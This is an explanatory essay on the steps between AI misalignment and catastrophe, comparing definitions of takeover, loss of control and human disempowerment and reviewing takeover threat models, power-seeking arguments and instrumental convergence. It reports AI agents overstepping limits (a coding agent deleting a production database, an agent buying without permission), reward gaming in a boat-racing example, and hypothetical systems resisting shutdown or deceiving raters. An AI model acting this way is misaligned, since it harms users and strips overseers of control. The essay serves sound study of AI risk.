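# Intermediate scenarios between AI misalignment and catastrophe

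## The missing step between misaligned AI and catastrophe

An intermediate scenario is a state of the world, or a course of events, that misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) systems could bring about and that could itself cause a catastrophe. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues objectives that its developers or users did not intend. The intermediate scenario researchers discuss most is AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Many people who warn about AI skip this step and argue directly from possible misalignment to possible catastrophe.

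The conclusion of that inference might well be true, but the inference leaves out most of what would have to happen first, and misalignment alone guarantees none of it. A shop's chatbot that has learned to keep customers talking instead of solving their problems is misaligned, but the result is only some annoyed customers. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned system would have to be far more capable and have access to things that matter. People would have to miss the problem or fail to stop it. Whatever the system gained would have to harm humanity, and the harm would have to be enormous and hard to undo.

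Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to a closely related inference, which goes directly from advanced intelligence to human extinction. They replace it with a sequence in which an AI process becomes hazardous and has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and the survivors cannot recover. They argue that each step needs its own argument, and that evidence for one does not automatically support the others. The final step to extinction is especially hard to establish. People live all over the globe, and some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others, so showing how AI could wreck the world's institutions does not show how everyone would die.

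### Hazards, fires and deaths

A fire in a block of flats illustrates the terms. Petrol stored in the stairwell and smoke alarms without batteries are *risk factors*, conditions that make a bad outcome more likely. A spark igniting petrol vapour is a *mechanism*, a causal process that leads from one state to another. The fire spreading from floor to floor is the *intermediate scenario*, and the deaths of residents are the *final outcome*.

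An intermediate scenario can have many causes and can end in more than one way, much like a building fire. An inspector who finds petrol in a building has learned something important, but not that people will die, because there may be a sprinkler system or the building may be empty. Removing the petrol does not make the building safe, because faulty wiring could start the same fire.

For AI, the risk factors include misalignment, high capability and weak oversight. Measuring one of these does not measure the danger itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating capabilities this way, calling them sources of risk and not risks themselves. A model's score on a test of hacking skill is an input to a risk model, and the output should be a likelihood and an amount of harm.

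The final outcome discussed is usually *existential catastrophe*. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the standard example, but Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly list extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-run course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it.

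The word "catastrophe" is less precise when used without a qualifier. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) applies the term "catastrophic" to risks of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order, and treats existential risks as a subset. A disaster that killed five million people would meet this definition, but humanity's long-term potential would very likely survive it. So an argument that establishes a catastrophe in Chin's broad sense does not necessarily establish one in Ord's.

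Disempowerment can also be either an intermediate state or the catastrophe itself. It is an intermediate state if humans could still regain power, but a permanent loss may already be the final harm, even if everyone is alive and well fed. The line between the intermediate stage and the catastrophe therefore depends partly on whether the loss can be reversed, which is hard to establish in advance.

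### Complaints about the gap

Several writers have noticed a missing step, though they do not all locate it in the same place. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, places it between AI systems gaining power and humans losing it. According to Bales, most discussion of takeover tries to show that AI systems might soon seize vast amounts of power. The further claim that humans would be disempowered as a result also needs support, but it is "comparatively neglected".

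The literature on takeover mostly uses "power" for things that help many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or useful technology. A company that builds a power station becomes more powerful in this sense, but its neighbours need not become less so. Whether humanity would lose power as AI systems gained it therefore depends on further empirical claims about the systems' goals and capabilities. This gap is easy to overlook because people often think of power as a fixed stock, so that whatever one side gains the other must lose.

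Bales's later paper describes the argument from power-seeking AI as well explored compared with other threat models, which are systematic assessments of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. This is consistent with the earlier complaint, because researchers have examined the first half of the argument, from goals to power, much more thoroughly than the second.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar jump in writing about "loss of control". Writers often imply that if humans lose control of AI systems, they will lose the ability to influence the world in the ways they want, but it is not always clear how this would happen. For example, a developer might be unable to shut down a copy of a model running on someone else's servers, while the food supply, the courts and the electricity grid carry on as before. That would be a serious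 failure, and quite possibly the start of something worse, but how it would lead there still needs to be described.

Chin's 2025 paper observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically do not explain how an existential catastrophe would physically happen. They argue instead that it is the default result once someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. Chin tries to be more concrete by dividing each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is that the AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The event comes from a work of fiction, and Chin concedes that some readers may find the exact pathway unrealistic. The criticism of takeover arguments looks justified, since even a paper written to supply concrete pathways takes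 this one from fiction.

Professional risk modellers make a broader version of this complaint, one that isn't limited to takeover. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, compare AI with nuclear power, aviation and other industries where risk modelling is routine. They find the public examples of AI risk scenarios helpful but incomplete, because the examples usually cover only one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. Public attempts to estimate risk mostly measure what models can do.

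Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into a *development model*, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a *risk model*, which explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe. Shah acknowledges in the slides that compelling examples did not yet exist. Shah also requires both models to use the same notion of a powerful AI system, which is easy to get wrong. Otherwise one can argue that a moderately clever system will probably arrive soon and that a nearly omnipotent one would be lethal, without showing that the system expected soon is dangerous.

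Writing down some intermediate steps is not enough either. Accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, do include such steps, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that people in these accounts hardly react. In the two accounts that the paper examines most closely, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička wants such scenarios to specify *social mechanisms*, the recurring processes by which people and institutions take up a technology, give it meaning or fight over it. This is a reasonable demand, but including these mechanisms would not necessarily make the scenarios less bleak. A popular backlash might halt a dangerous trend, merely delay it, or set off a conflict that does damage of its own.

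### Can one skip the middle on purpose?

Some people defend the jump. A reader of one well-known introduction to AI risk objected that its last story glosses over all the intermediate steps until, one day, everyone in the world suddenly dies. The author replied that the story was about a fast takeover by a self-improving system. In that case a sudden end is exactly what one should expect, and the steps that other writers describe for slower takeovers do not apply. Guessing at the technology involved would also make the story less likely to be true. (The author personally thought slower scenarios far more likely, but wanted to represent the significant fraction of people in the field who disagree.)

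The point about guessing is correct. Adding details to a story can never make it more probable, so nobody should read a particular scenario as a forecast. But someone who declines to name a route to catastrophe still has to support the claim that at least one exists and that the AI would find it. We can be confident that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner, without predicting any moves, because there is a long record of such games and the beginner cannot add pieces or call for help. There is no such record of superintelligent AI against humanity, and people opposing the AI could call on others for help.

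Another participant in the same discussion, an AI researcher who does worry about fast takeover, suggested a middle course of offering some guesses as illustrations while accepting that any one sudden-death story is probably wrong. This fits how Bales describes the purpose of threat models. When NASA considers how a space mission could go badly wrong, it looks for failures plausible enough to explore or guard against, without trying to prove that any of them will happen. A scenario can be useful for that purpose even if it is unlikely.

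### A model in three layers

The AI Transition Model, an online project about how the arrival of advanced AI might turn out, puts intermediate scenarios in their own layer between causes and outcomes. *Root Factors* lists seven causes: misalignment potential, AI capabilities, AI uses, AI ownership, civilisational competence (how well humanity understands the risks and coordinates its response), transition turbulence (instability during the change) and misuse potential. *Ultimate Outcomes* describes two outcomes, which are whether an existential catastrophe happens and how good the long-term future is. The three scenarios in between, which the project confusingly calls "ultimate scenarios", are AI takeover, catastrophe that humans cause with AI, and long-term lock-in, meaning the permanent entrenchment of some set of values or powers.

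*Ultimate Scenarios* distinguishes scenarios from the mechanisms that contribute to them. Deceptive alignment is a mechanism in which a system appears aligned during training and pursues different goals in deployment. AI takeover is a scenario that could result from one or more such mechanisms. This distinction is useful for interpreting evidence. Researchers who catch a model behaving deceptively in a laboratory have evidence about a mechanism, but in a weaker system or under better supervision, the same mechanism might only lead a company to withdraw a product.

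The best of the project's four reasons for the middle layer is that different scenarios call for different remedies. Technical alignment work addresses takeover, but it does little about a terrorist with a perfectly obedient AI. Preventing misuse and coordinating between countries matter more against that threat, while lock-in calls for spreading power and designing institutions well. The project also argues, sensibly, that organisations can plan for a takeover more easily than for an abstract rise in existential risk, and that the layer connects to existing threat models such as Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI.

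The remaining reason is that the layer clarifies causal chains, but it does so less than the project promises. In the project's example, failed alignment leads to misaligned goals, then to AI taking over, then to catastrophe. This is better than linking failed alignment directly to catastrophe. Naming the intermediate scenario shows where an argument is needed, but the project doesn't explain how takeover would lead to catastrophe, and that link includes the step Bales calls neglected.

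The project also scores each factor's influence on each scenario from 0 to 100. Misalignment potential gets 85 for takeover, 60 for lock-in and 30 for human-caused catastrophe; misuse potential gets 25, 35 and 90. The ordering is plausible, but the numbers deserve very little weight because language models wrote much of the project's material, and a score without a citation may be a model's guess. The project classes an authoritarian lock-in as a "safe dystopia", with a low level of existential catastrophe and a poor long-term future. This conflicts with Ord's definition, under which a permanent dystopian dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe.

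*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides the path to catastrophe differently, into three stages that apply to any extinction risk. The risk starts causing damage, reaches global scale and then reaches everyone. The matching layers of defence are prevention, response and resilience.

| Proposal | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Transition Model | Root factors, such as misalignment potential | Takeover, human-caused catastrophe or lock-in | Existential catastrophe; quality of the long-term future |
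| Chin, for sudden loss of control | Hazard: superintelligent AI | Event: the AI makes weapons | Consequence: extinction |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Damage starts | Damage reaches global scale | Damage reaches everyone |
| Sienicki and Sienicki, for routes through a disaster | Hazardous AI process | Effects spread, intervention fails, civilisation-scale catastrophe | Recovery fails, existential outcome |

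Any such scheme can miss routes that go around its middle. Sienicki and Sienicki make this precise with a little probability theory. Let *C* be a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let *E* be an existential outcome. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*).

The first term covers existential outcomes that occur along with the catastrophe. The last covers those that occur without it, for instance if humans permanently lost their influence by delegating more and more to AI for convenience, without any disaster. Anyone who estimates only the first term is implicitly treating the last as zero.

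For misaligned AI, the route that most needs examining has four stages:

misaligned goals → AI power → human disempowerment → final harm

For misaligned goals to lead to AI power by this route, the systems must have reason to seek power and must gain it despite developers, rivals and safeguards. For that power to disempower humans, humans must lose something as a result. For final harm to follow, the disempowerment must be permanent or lead to extinction or some other lasting loss. If any of these steps fails, this route is blocked, but people could still hand power to AI systems or use obedient ones to kill.

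## How takeover, loss of control and disempowerment differ

"Takeover", "loss of control" and "disempowerment" all describe the stage between AI misalignment and catastrophe in which AI systems have gained power and humans have lost it. They mean different things, so an argument that establishes one may not establish the others.

An *AI takeover* is an event in which AI systems disempower humanity by seizing power. *Human disempowerment* is a condition in which humans have lost power over their own lives or over the course of civilisation, whatever the cause. Bales divides it into domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Every takeover involves disempowerment, but humans can lose power without a takeover. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, though definitions differ on how severe and lasting this must be. A *decisive strategic advantage*,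 a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. A *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can prevent the final harm.

A military coup shows how these terms differ. If an army stops obeying the president, the president has lost control of it, even if the soldiers just go home. If the generals seize power and rule by decree, they have carried out a takeover, and the citizens are disempowered because they cannot vote the generals out. The army may have been able to defeat every other force in the country for decades without using that advantage. The point of no return might be the night the last loyal regiment surrendered, or a promotion years earlier that seemed unimportant at the time.

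Someone can hold a decisive strategic advantage and never use it. The holder could be a government with perfectly obedient AI rather than an AI system. An AI system that had such an advantage but left humans in charge would not have taken over, though humans would govern only as long as the system allowed it. Many AI systems could also displace humans from one institution after another without any system or coalition ever having a lead over everyone else.

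The point of no return can come before a takeover, if a system has already made itself impossible to stop, or well after it, if a revolt could still succeed. People may not notice when it passes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to tell when humans lose control, especially in advance. They also describe an earlier "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems could cause a loss of control if something triggered it. They think society could stop that state from going further, so it is not yet a point of no return.

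### When is control lost?

Of the three terms, loss of control is the one used in regulation and official reports, and it is the hardest to define. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls it "quite slippery".

Other industries' uses of "loss of control" do little to clarify what it means for AI. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation the phrase can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity to someone gaining unauthorised access to personal data.

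The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that helps providers comply with the AI Act, according to a statement by its drafters hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The Code describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This description does not cover whether humans can regain that ability.

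The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, uses a stricter definition. AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues, comparing that edition with the Code, pointed out that this wording left open whether a case where recovery was possible but very costly would count as loss of control. The 2026 edition's main text counts such cases, although its glossary keeps the old wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

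A scenario can fit the new wording but not the old one. Suppose the only way to stop an AI system is to switch off a continent's electricity for a month. The old wording doesn't fit because the path to regaining control is clear, but the new one does because the cost is enormous.

Whether humans can regain control also depends on human preparation. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) builds a taxonomy on the Report's distinction and argues that preparation can turn "impossible" cases into "extremely costly" ones. For instance, if people can shut down power stations by hand, a system that would otherwise have had a decisive strategic advantage may not have one. Gruetzemacher adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, though they would probably lock in a worse future indefinitely.

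Read literally, the EU wording covers everyday failures. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that deleted a company's production database after users had told it not to change anything. In another case, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without permission when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a *systemic risk*, which must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Their reading is sensible, but it takes the severity requirement from another part of the Code and still doesn't require the loss of control to be permanent.

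Some definitions of loss of control are looser still. The one in a 2025 bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), sets the threshold at the point where a model has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit undesired outcomes. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by level. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain, which is very bad but not necessarily irreversible.

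Definitions also differ on whose control has to be lost. If criminals steal a model and it obeys them, it is still under someone's control, so it does not meet the Report's definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. The stolen model seems to meet that definition, although the paper focuses on systems that resist oversight and seek power.

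Uuk and colleagues also separate control from alignment. A system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, but a misaligned system may stay under control too if the safety measures around it are good enough.

### Active and passive loss

The 2026 Report distinguishes two forms of loss of control. In the *active* form, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by disabling the mechanisms people use to oversee them. In the *passive* form, people rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society that their control erodes.

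The House of Lords Library, drawing on the Report's 2025 edition, gives several reasons the passive form might arise. AI decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. People may trust automated decisions too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. A benefits office, for example, could lose control of its AI system even if the system never resisted oversight. Staff might stop checking its decisions and experienced caseworkers might retire, so that after ten years nobody there could do the job or spot a bad rule.

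Active loss of control does not require misalignment, because someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control. The 2026 Report mentions malice as a possible motive, along with the belief that less human control would be good. It also notes that people who have grown attached to AI systems may want to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. The chain that starts from misaligned goals therefore covers only some of the active cases.

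It covers the passive ones even less well, since every system involved might be doing exactly what its users asked. The 2026 Report covers only active loss in its chapter on loss of control, and discusses scenarios similar to the passive form under human autonomy. A reader who treats that chapter's evidence as covering loss of control in general will overlook the passive form.

Gruetzemacher instead distinguishes *adversarial* from *accidental* loss of control. Accidental loss includes overdependence on AI and groups of AI agents that compete for energy or money faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher separates the two because they call for different responses. An adversary adapts to whatever people do, so people need measures they can escalate, whereas an accident may stop once an automatic circuit-breaker cuts the connection, much as exchanges halt trading in a crash.

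### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to learn what researchers have in mind when they describe a loss of control. They looked for detailed accounts of how an AI system could cause some outcome, and kept the 40 scenarios that could reasonably fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage.

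The taxonomy has two axes. *Severity* is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm by stopping both the AI system and any process it has set off. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen ones back up. A disaster that killed a million people in an hour and then ended would therefore have low persistence, even though it would be irreversible.

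The three degrees are:

- **Deviation**, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control**, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one example, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
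- **Strict loss of control**, which is maximally severe and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss lies at about $1.4 billion of damage. It comes from a US government risk assessment of 2011, whose highest economic threshold for a national-level event was $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. To plot the scenarios, they convert damage into a score:

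score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The constant stands for $550 trillion, the value assigned to human extinction, so extinction scores 100. The $1.4 billion line scores about 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and the other four end in extinction. The bounded ones are two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. So when researchers describe loss of control concretely, they most often describe a bounded form, and much of what they fear from it falls short of an existential catastrophe.

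The count is small, though, and the method affected it. As Stix and colleagues acknowledge, the cost of extinction is easy to estimate because everyone dies. Extinction scenarios therefore pass the test of concreteness more easily than others. They left out human disempowerment because its cost was too uncertain to estimate. Because no scenario fell below $1.4 billion, they also infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" to mean such small events. This is weak evidence, because someone writing about the dangers of future AI has little reason to work out a small accident in detail.

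A more basic problem is that the graph has only one dimension, because Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore scores equally on both. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss as high severity with low persistence, which is a useful category, but no scenario could appear at that spot on the graph. Using two axes is a good idea, but each needs its own measurement.

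The degrees of loss of control also fall at different stages on the path to catastrophe. A bounded loss can be an intermediate scenario, since people might contain it or it might get worse. A strict loss, as Stix and colleagues illustrate it, is already the final harm.

### Control over what?

All these definitions concern control *of AI systems*, whereas Chin and colleagues start from what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control winning, because luck is not reliable. Succeeding at one step toward a goal may also not be enough to achieve it, since a farmer with a good harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook.

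On this account, control has four requirements. A city that wants clean tap water can illustrate them:

- **Goal-setting.** The city must be able to choose a standard for its water and change it later, for example when doctors discover a new pollutant.
- **A control loop.** Someone or something must measure the water, decide what to do and intervene, over and over again.
- **Requisite variety.** The waterworks must have enough capacity and enough different responses to cope with whatever disturbs the supply, such as a flood or a chemical spill. The idea comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby.
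- **Goal alignment.** The aims of everyone involved must fit together well enough. A contractor who earns more by skipping tests will undermine the city's goal.

If any one of these fails, the city can lose control of its water, and an AI system could cause the failure without running anything. Chin and colleagues point to courts and academic journals facing large volumes of AI-generated fake evidence and submissions. Requisite variety fails because the environment produces more disturbances than the institution can handle, even though no AI system is deciding cases or editing journals. Likewise, if doctors lose skills through long reliance on AI, a hospital can become less able to treat its patients without the AI becoming more powerful. Chin and colleagues therefore conclude that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that this can happen with AI far below superintelligence.

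Control is relative to who has it and at what level. A courier company may deliver its parcels on time even while one of its drivers is lost. Similarly, Chin and colleagues allow that humanity might keep control of what it values without directly controlling AI systems.

If control is treated as a matter of degree, people who have never fully controlled their economy can still have much less control of it than before. This largely answers the objection, raised by some writers, that humans cannot lose control because they never had it. A greater difficulty is that the definition used by Chin and colleagues is broad enough to cover droughts and recessions, which can also stop people from reliably getting what they want. They accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. The definition is therefore poor at distinguishing AI catastrophes from other events, although it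 shows well what humans would have lost in such a catastrophe. Loss of control in this sense is also close to human disempowerment, as Chin and colleagues note when they compare it with Bales's work.

### Four hard cases

The differences between the terms are clearest in cases where not all of them apply. In the first of four such cases, an AI agent escapes its developer's supervision and the developer shuts it down a day later. In the second, an AI system seizes power over the world and treats people well. In the third, a faulty AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the fourth, a society willingly hands its important decisions to AI.

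| Case | AI takeover | Loss of control, EU Code | Loss of control, 2026 Report | Loss of control, Chin and colleagues | Human disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shut down after a day | No | Yes, read literally | No, unless stopping it was extremely costly | Yes, for the developer, for a day | No |
| Takeover by a kind AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least over the course of civilisation | Yes |
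| Extinction through a false alarm | No | Arguable | No | Yes, completely | Only because nobody is left |
| Willing handover | No | Only if people can no longer direct or stop the systems | Yes, in the passive form, if taking control back is extremely costly or impossible | If people can no longer set and achieve their goals | If people cannot take the decisions back |

The escaped agent would be a deviation in Apollo's scheme, provided it did less than $1.4 billion of damage. The escape is harder to classify while it is happening than in hindsight. For a few hours, the developer may see no clear path to regaining control, and the Report's older wording would then apply. The newer wording depends on what recovery would actually cost, which the developer may learn only by attempting it.

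The kind takeover shows that disempowerment and harm are separate questions. People might live longer and more freely than they do now, with more power over their daily lives, and still have no say in where civilisation goes. Apollo's taxonomy has no place for this case because it covers only bad outcomes. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people don't control their supply of food and medicine if it arrives whatever they do. Whether a permanent arrangement like this would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether humanity's long-term potential includes governing itself, and people who agree on all the facts could disagree about that.

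In the false-alarm case, the warning system never gains any power. It cannot launch a weapon or stop anyone from switching it off, and people decide for themselves to act on its report. It is uncertain whether this is loss of control under the EU definition, because an unreliable system is arguably one that humans cannot "reliably direct". Chin and colleagues count the end of an entity's existence as a complete loss of its ability to set goals, so human extinction is a loss of control on their definition. If the case counts as loss of control at all, it would fall in the strict degree of Apollo's scheme, alongside extinctions that follow a takeover. But stopping AI systems from seeking power would not prevent it, while requiring officers to confirm every alarm by independent means might.

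Whether people lose power by willingly handing it over depends on whether they can take it back. A patient who lets a surgeon make the decisions during an operation has not lost power in any worrying sense, because the arrangement ends when the patient wakes up. Voters who freely elect a leader who then abolishes elections have lost power despite their original consent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a related route, in which people lose control because they deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Uuk and colleagues leave delegated control out of their study.

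Dependence on AI makes loss of control harder to classify. Suppose people can still switch every system off, but doing so would halt food deliveries and hospital care for months. Under the EU wording they have not lost control, because they can still shut the models down. Under the 2026 Report's wording they arguably have, because regaining control would be extremely damaging. The Report's definition is therefore broader than the EU's in this case, although it was stricter for the escaped agent.

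## What misaligned AI needs in order to gain power

A misaligned AI system could threaten humanity by gaining power only if seven things were true. It would have to plan toward goals, those goals would have to differ from the ones its developers intended, and they would have to give it a reason to seek power. It would need enough capability to succeed and enough access to the world to use that capability. People would have to miss the problem or fail to correct it, and a local incident would have to grow into a global one. Bales mostly assumes all this to ask what would happen to humans next, but acknowledges that many people, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, doubt it.

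Words such as "plan" and "seek" describe how a system behaves. They do not imply that it is conscious, or that it dislikes anyone.

### Two arguments and a list of conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses six premises about the period up to 2070 to argue for the whole sequence. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

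1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and their models of the world will show what gaining power would achieve.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use.
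4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Leonard Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It relies on four substantive premises. The first is that humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it. The second is that if humanity can build such AI, somebody will. The third is that if somebody does, at least one such system will be misaligned. The fourth is that, in that case, at least one of the misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity.

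A fifth premise, that a capable system that tries will succeed, is true by definition. Dung calls a system capable only if it would succeed whenever it tried, as a chess champion would against an amateur. The first premise therefore covers access to the world, the failure of safeguards and the global spread of the problem, as well as intelligence. Someone who expects brilliant AI but also expects governments to stop any system that goes wrong should reject the first premise.

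Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions to examine when an AI system acts largely on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Persistence means that the activity continues over time. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt when a plan fails. They stress that the list is not a checklist, because one brief action could do lasting damage and a system with little autonomy could still help a harmful user. They treat misalignment as an additional factor and do not think that power-seeking follows from capability.

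The premises and conditions match the seven links roughly as follows.

| Link | Carlsmith's premises | Dung's premises | Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning toward goals | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Autonomy |
| Unintended goals | 3 | 3 | Misalignment, as a further factor |
| A reason to seek power | 3, 4 | 4 | None |
| Capability | 1, 5 | 1 | Capability, strategic competence |
| Access | 2, 4 | 1 | Access, persistence |
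| Failed detection and correction | 5 | 1 | Weak safeguards |
| Growth to global scale | 5 | 1 | None |

### Planning toward goals

A system plans in the relevant sense if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that further its objectives. Writing a business plan on request counts as planning only if the system does it to bring something about. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does plan in this sense, but it models only the game. Carlsmith therefore adds *strategic awareness*, which requires a model of the world good enough to represent, for example, what would happen if the system had more computing power or stopped people from turning it off.

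Useful AI may not need to be like this. Translating a letter or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require strategic planning, and specialised tools often beat general ones. Carlsmith admits that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI system would need for a given task.

Developers may build AI that can plan because people want it to do things like run companies and win wars, which take long sequences of steps in changing conditions. Splitting the work among simpler programs may not prevent this kind of planning. If one program proposed business plans, another predicted their profits and a third checked whether they were legal, together they would plan like a chief executive, although none of them did so alone. A system might also develop the ability to plan without its developers asking for it.

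Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if planning systems turned out to have no special advantage. There is now little reason for that comfort, because AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Goals that nobody intended

Misaligned behaviour is competent behaviour aimed at the wrong goals. Carlsmith says it is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation.

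Developers can end up with misaligned AI in two ways. First, they may reward the wrong thing. Developers trained one AI to race a boat by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. Second, they may reward the right thing and still get a system that pursues something else. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system rewarded for reaching the exit may learn to look for green arrows instead. Nobody can tell which goal it learned until it is put in a maze where the arrow is away from the exit.

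Knowing what people want is different from pursuing it, so a very capable system could be misaligned even though it would probably know what its developers meant. Suppose that developers train clever agents by rewarding them with bananas. The agents might come to understand "aligned behaviour" better than any human does, and behave accordingly for as long as this brought them bananas. High intelligence wouldn't guarantee good goals either, since a system might write excellent essays on ethics without its conclusions affecting its goals.

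A better objection is that models trained on human feedback mostly do what their users ask. In an online discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, the reply was that they sometimes don't, and that the good behaviour might stop once a system could get higher ratings by deceiving its raters. That could be right. If so, good behaviour in today's systems is weak evidence about how stronger ones will behave, which makes the claim hard to test before it matters.

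Carlsmith imagines a misaligned AI that threatens no more than a town. It runs an electricity grid and is supposed to supply towns A and B, but because of a flaw in its objectives it supplies only town A during certain storms. People in town B could die, but civilisation would carry on because the AI, as described, does not try to gain or keep power.

### Why power helps with so many goals

The grid system would be much more worrying if it broke into other computers to improve its storm forecasts, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. Extra computing power and staying in operation would help it supply town A, but they would help just as much if its goal were to supply only town B or to keep the voltage perfectly steady. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that the same means are useful for many different final goals. The usual examples include self-preservation, keeping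 one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Suppose a system will end up in one of ten states. In one, somebody has switched it off, and it can reach the other nine only by staying on. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, staying on is the better choice in nine cases out of ten, even though staying on is not itself the goal.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that all goals are equally likely. Developers do not choose goals at random, and they have good reason to train against goals that favour resisting shutdown. More elaborate mathematical results have a similar limit. They show that the best possible strategies tend to keep options open or seek power in certain models of decision-making, but, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, this does not establish that trained systems follow those strategies.

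Instrumental convergence is therefore a tendency, which particular goals and training methods can weaken or block. The grid system's goal might be narrow enough that more resources would make no difference once town A had electricity. Or the goal might cover only the next few hours, in which case a power station that takes years to build would be useless. A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety, since a very capable system could do a lot of harm in an afternoon. People also want AI systems with long horizons, to run factories and manage research programmes that last for years.

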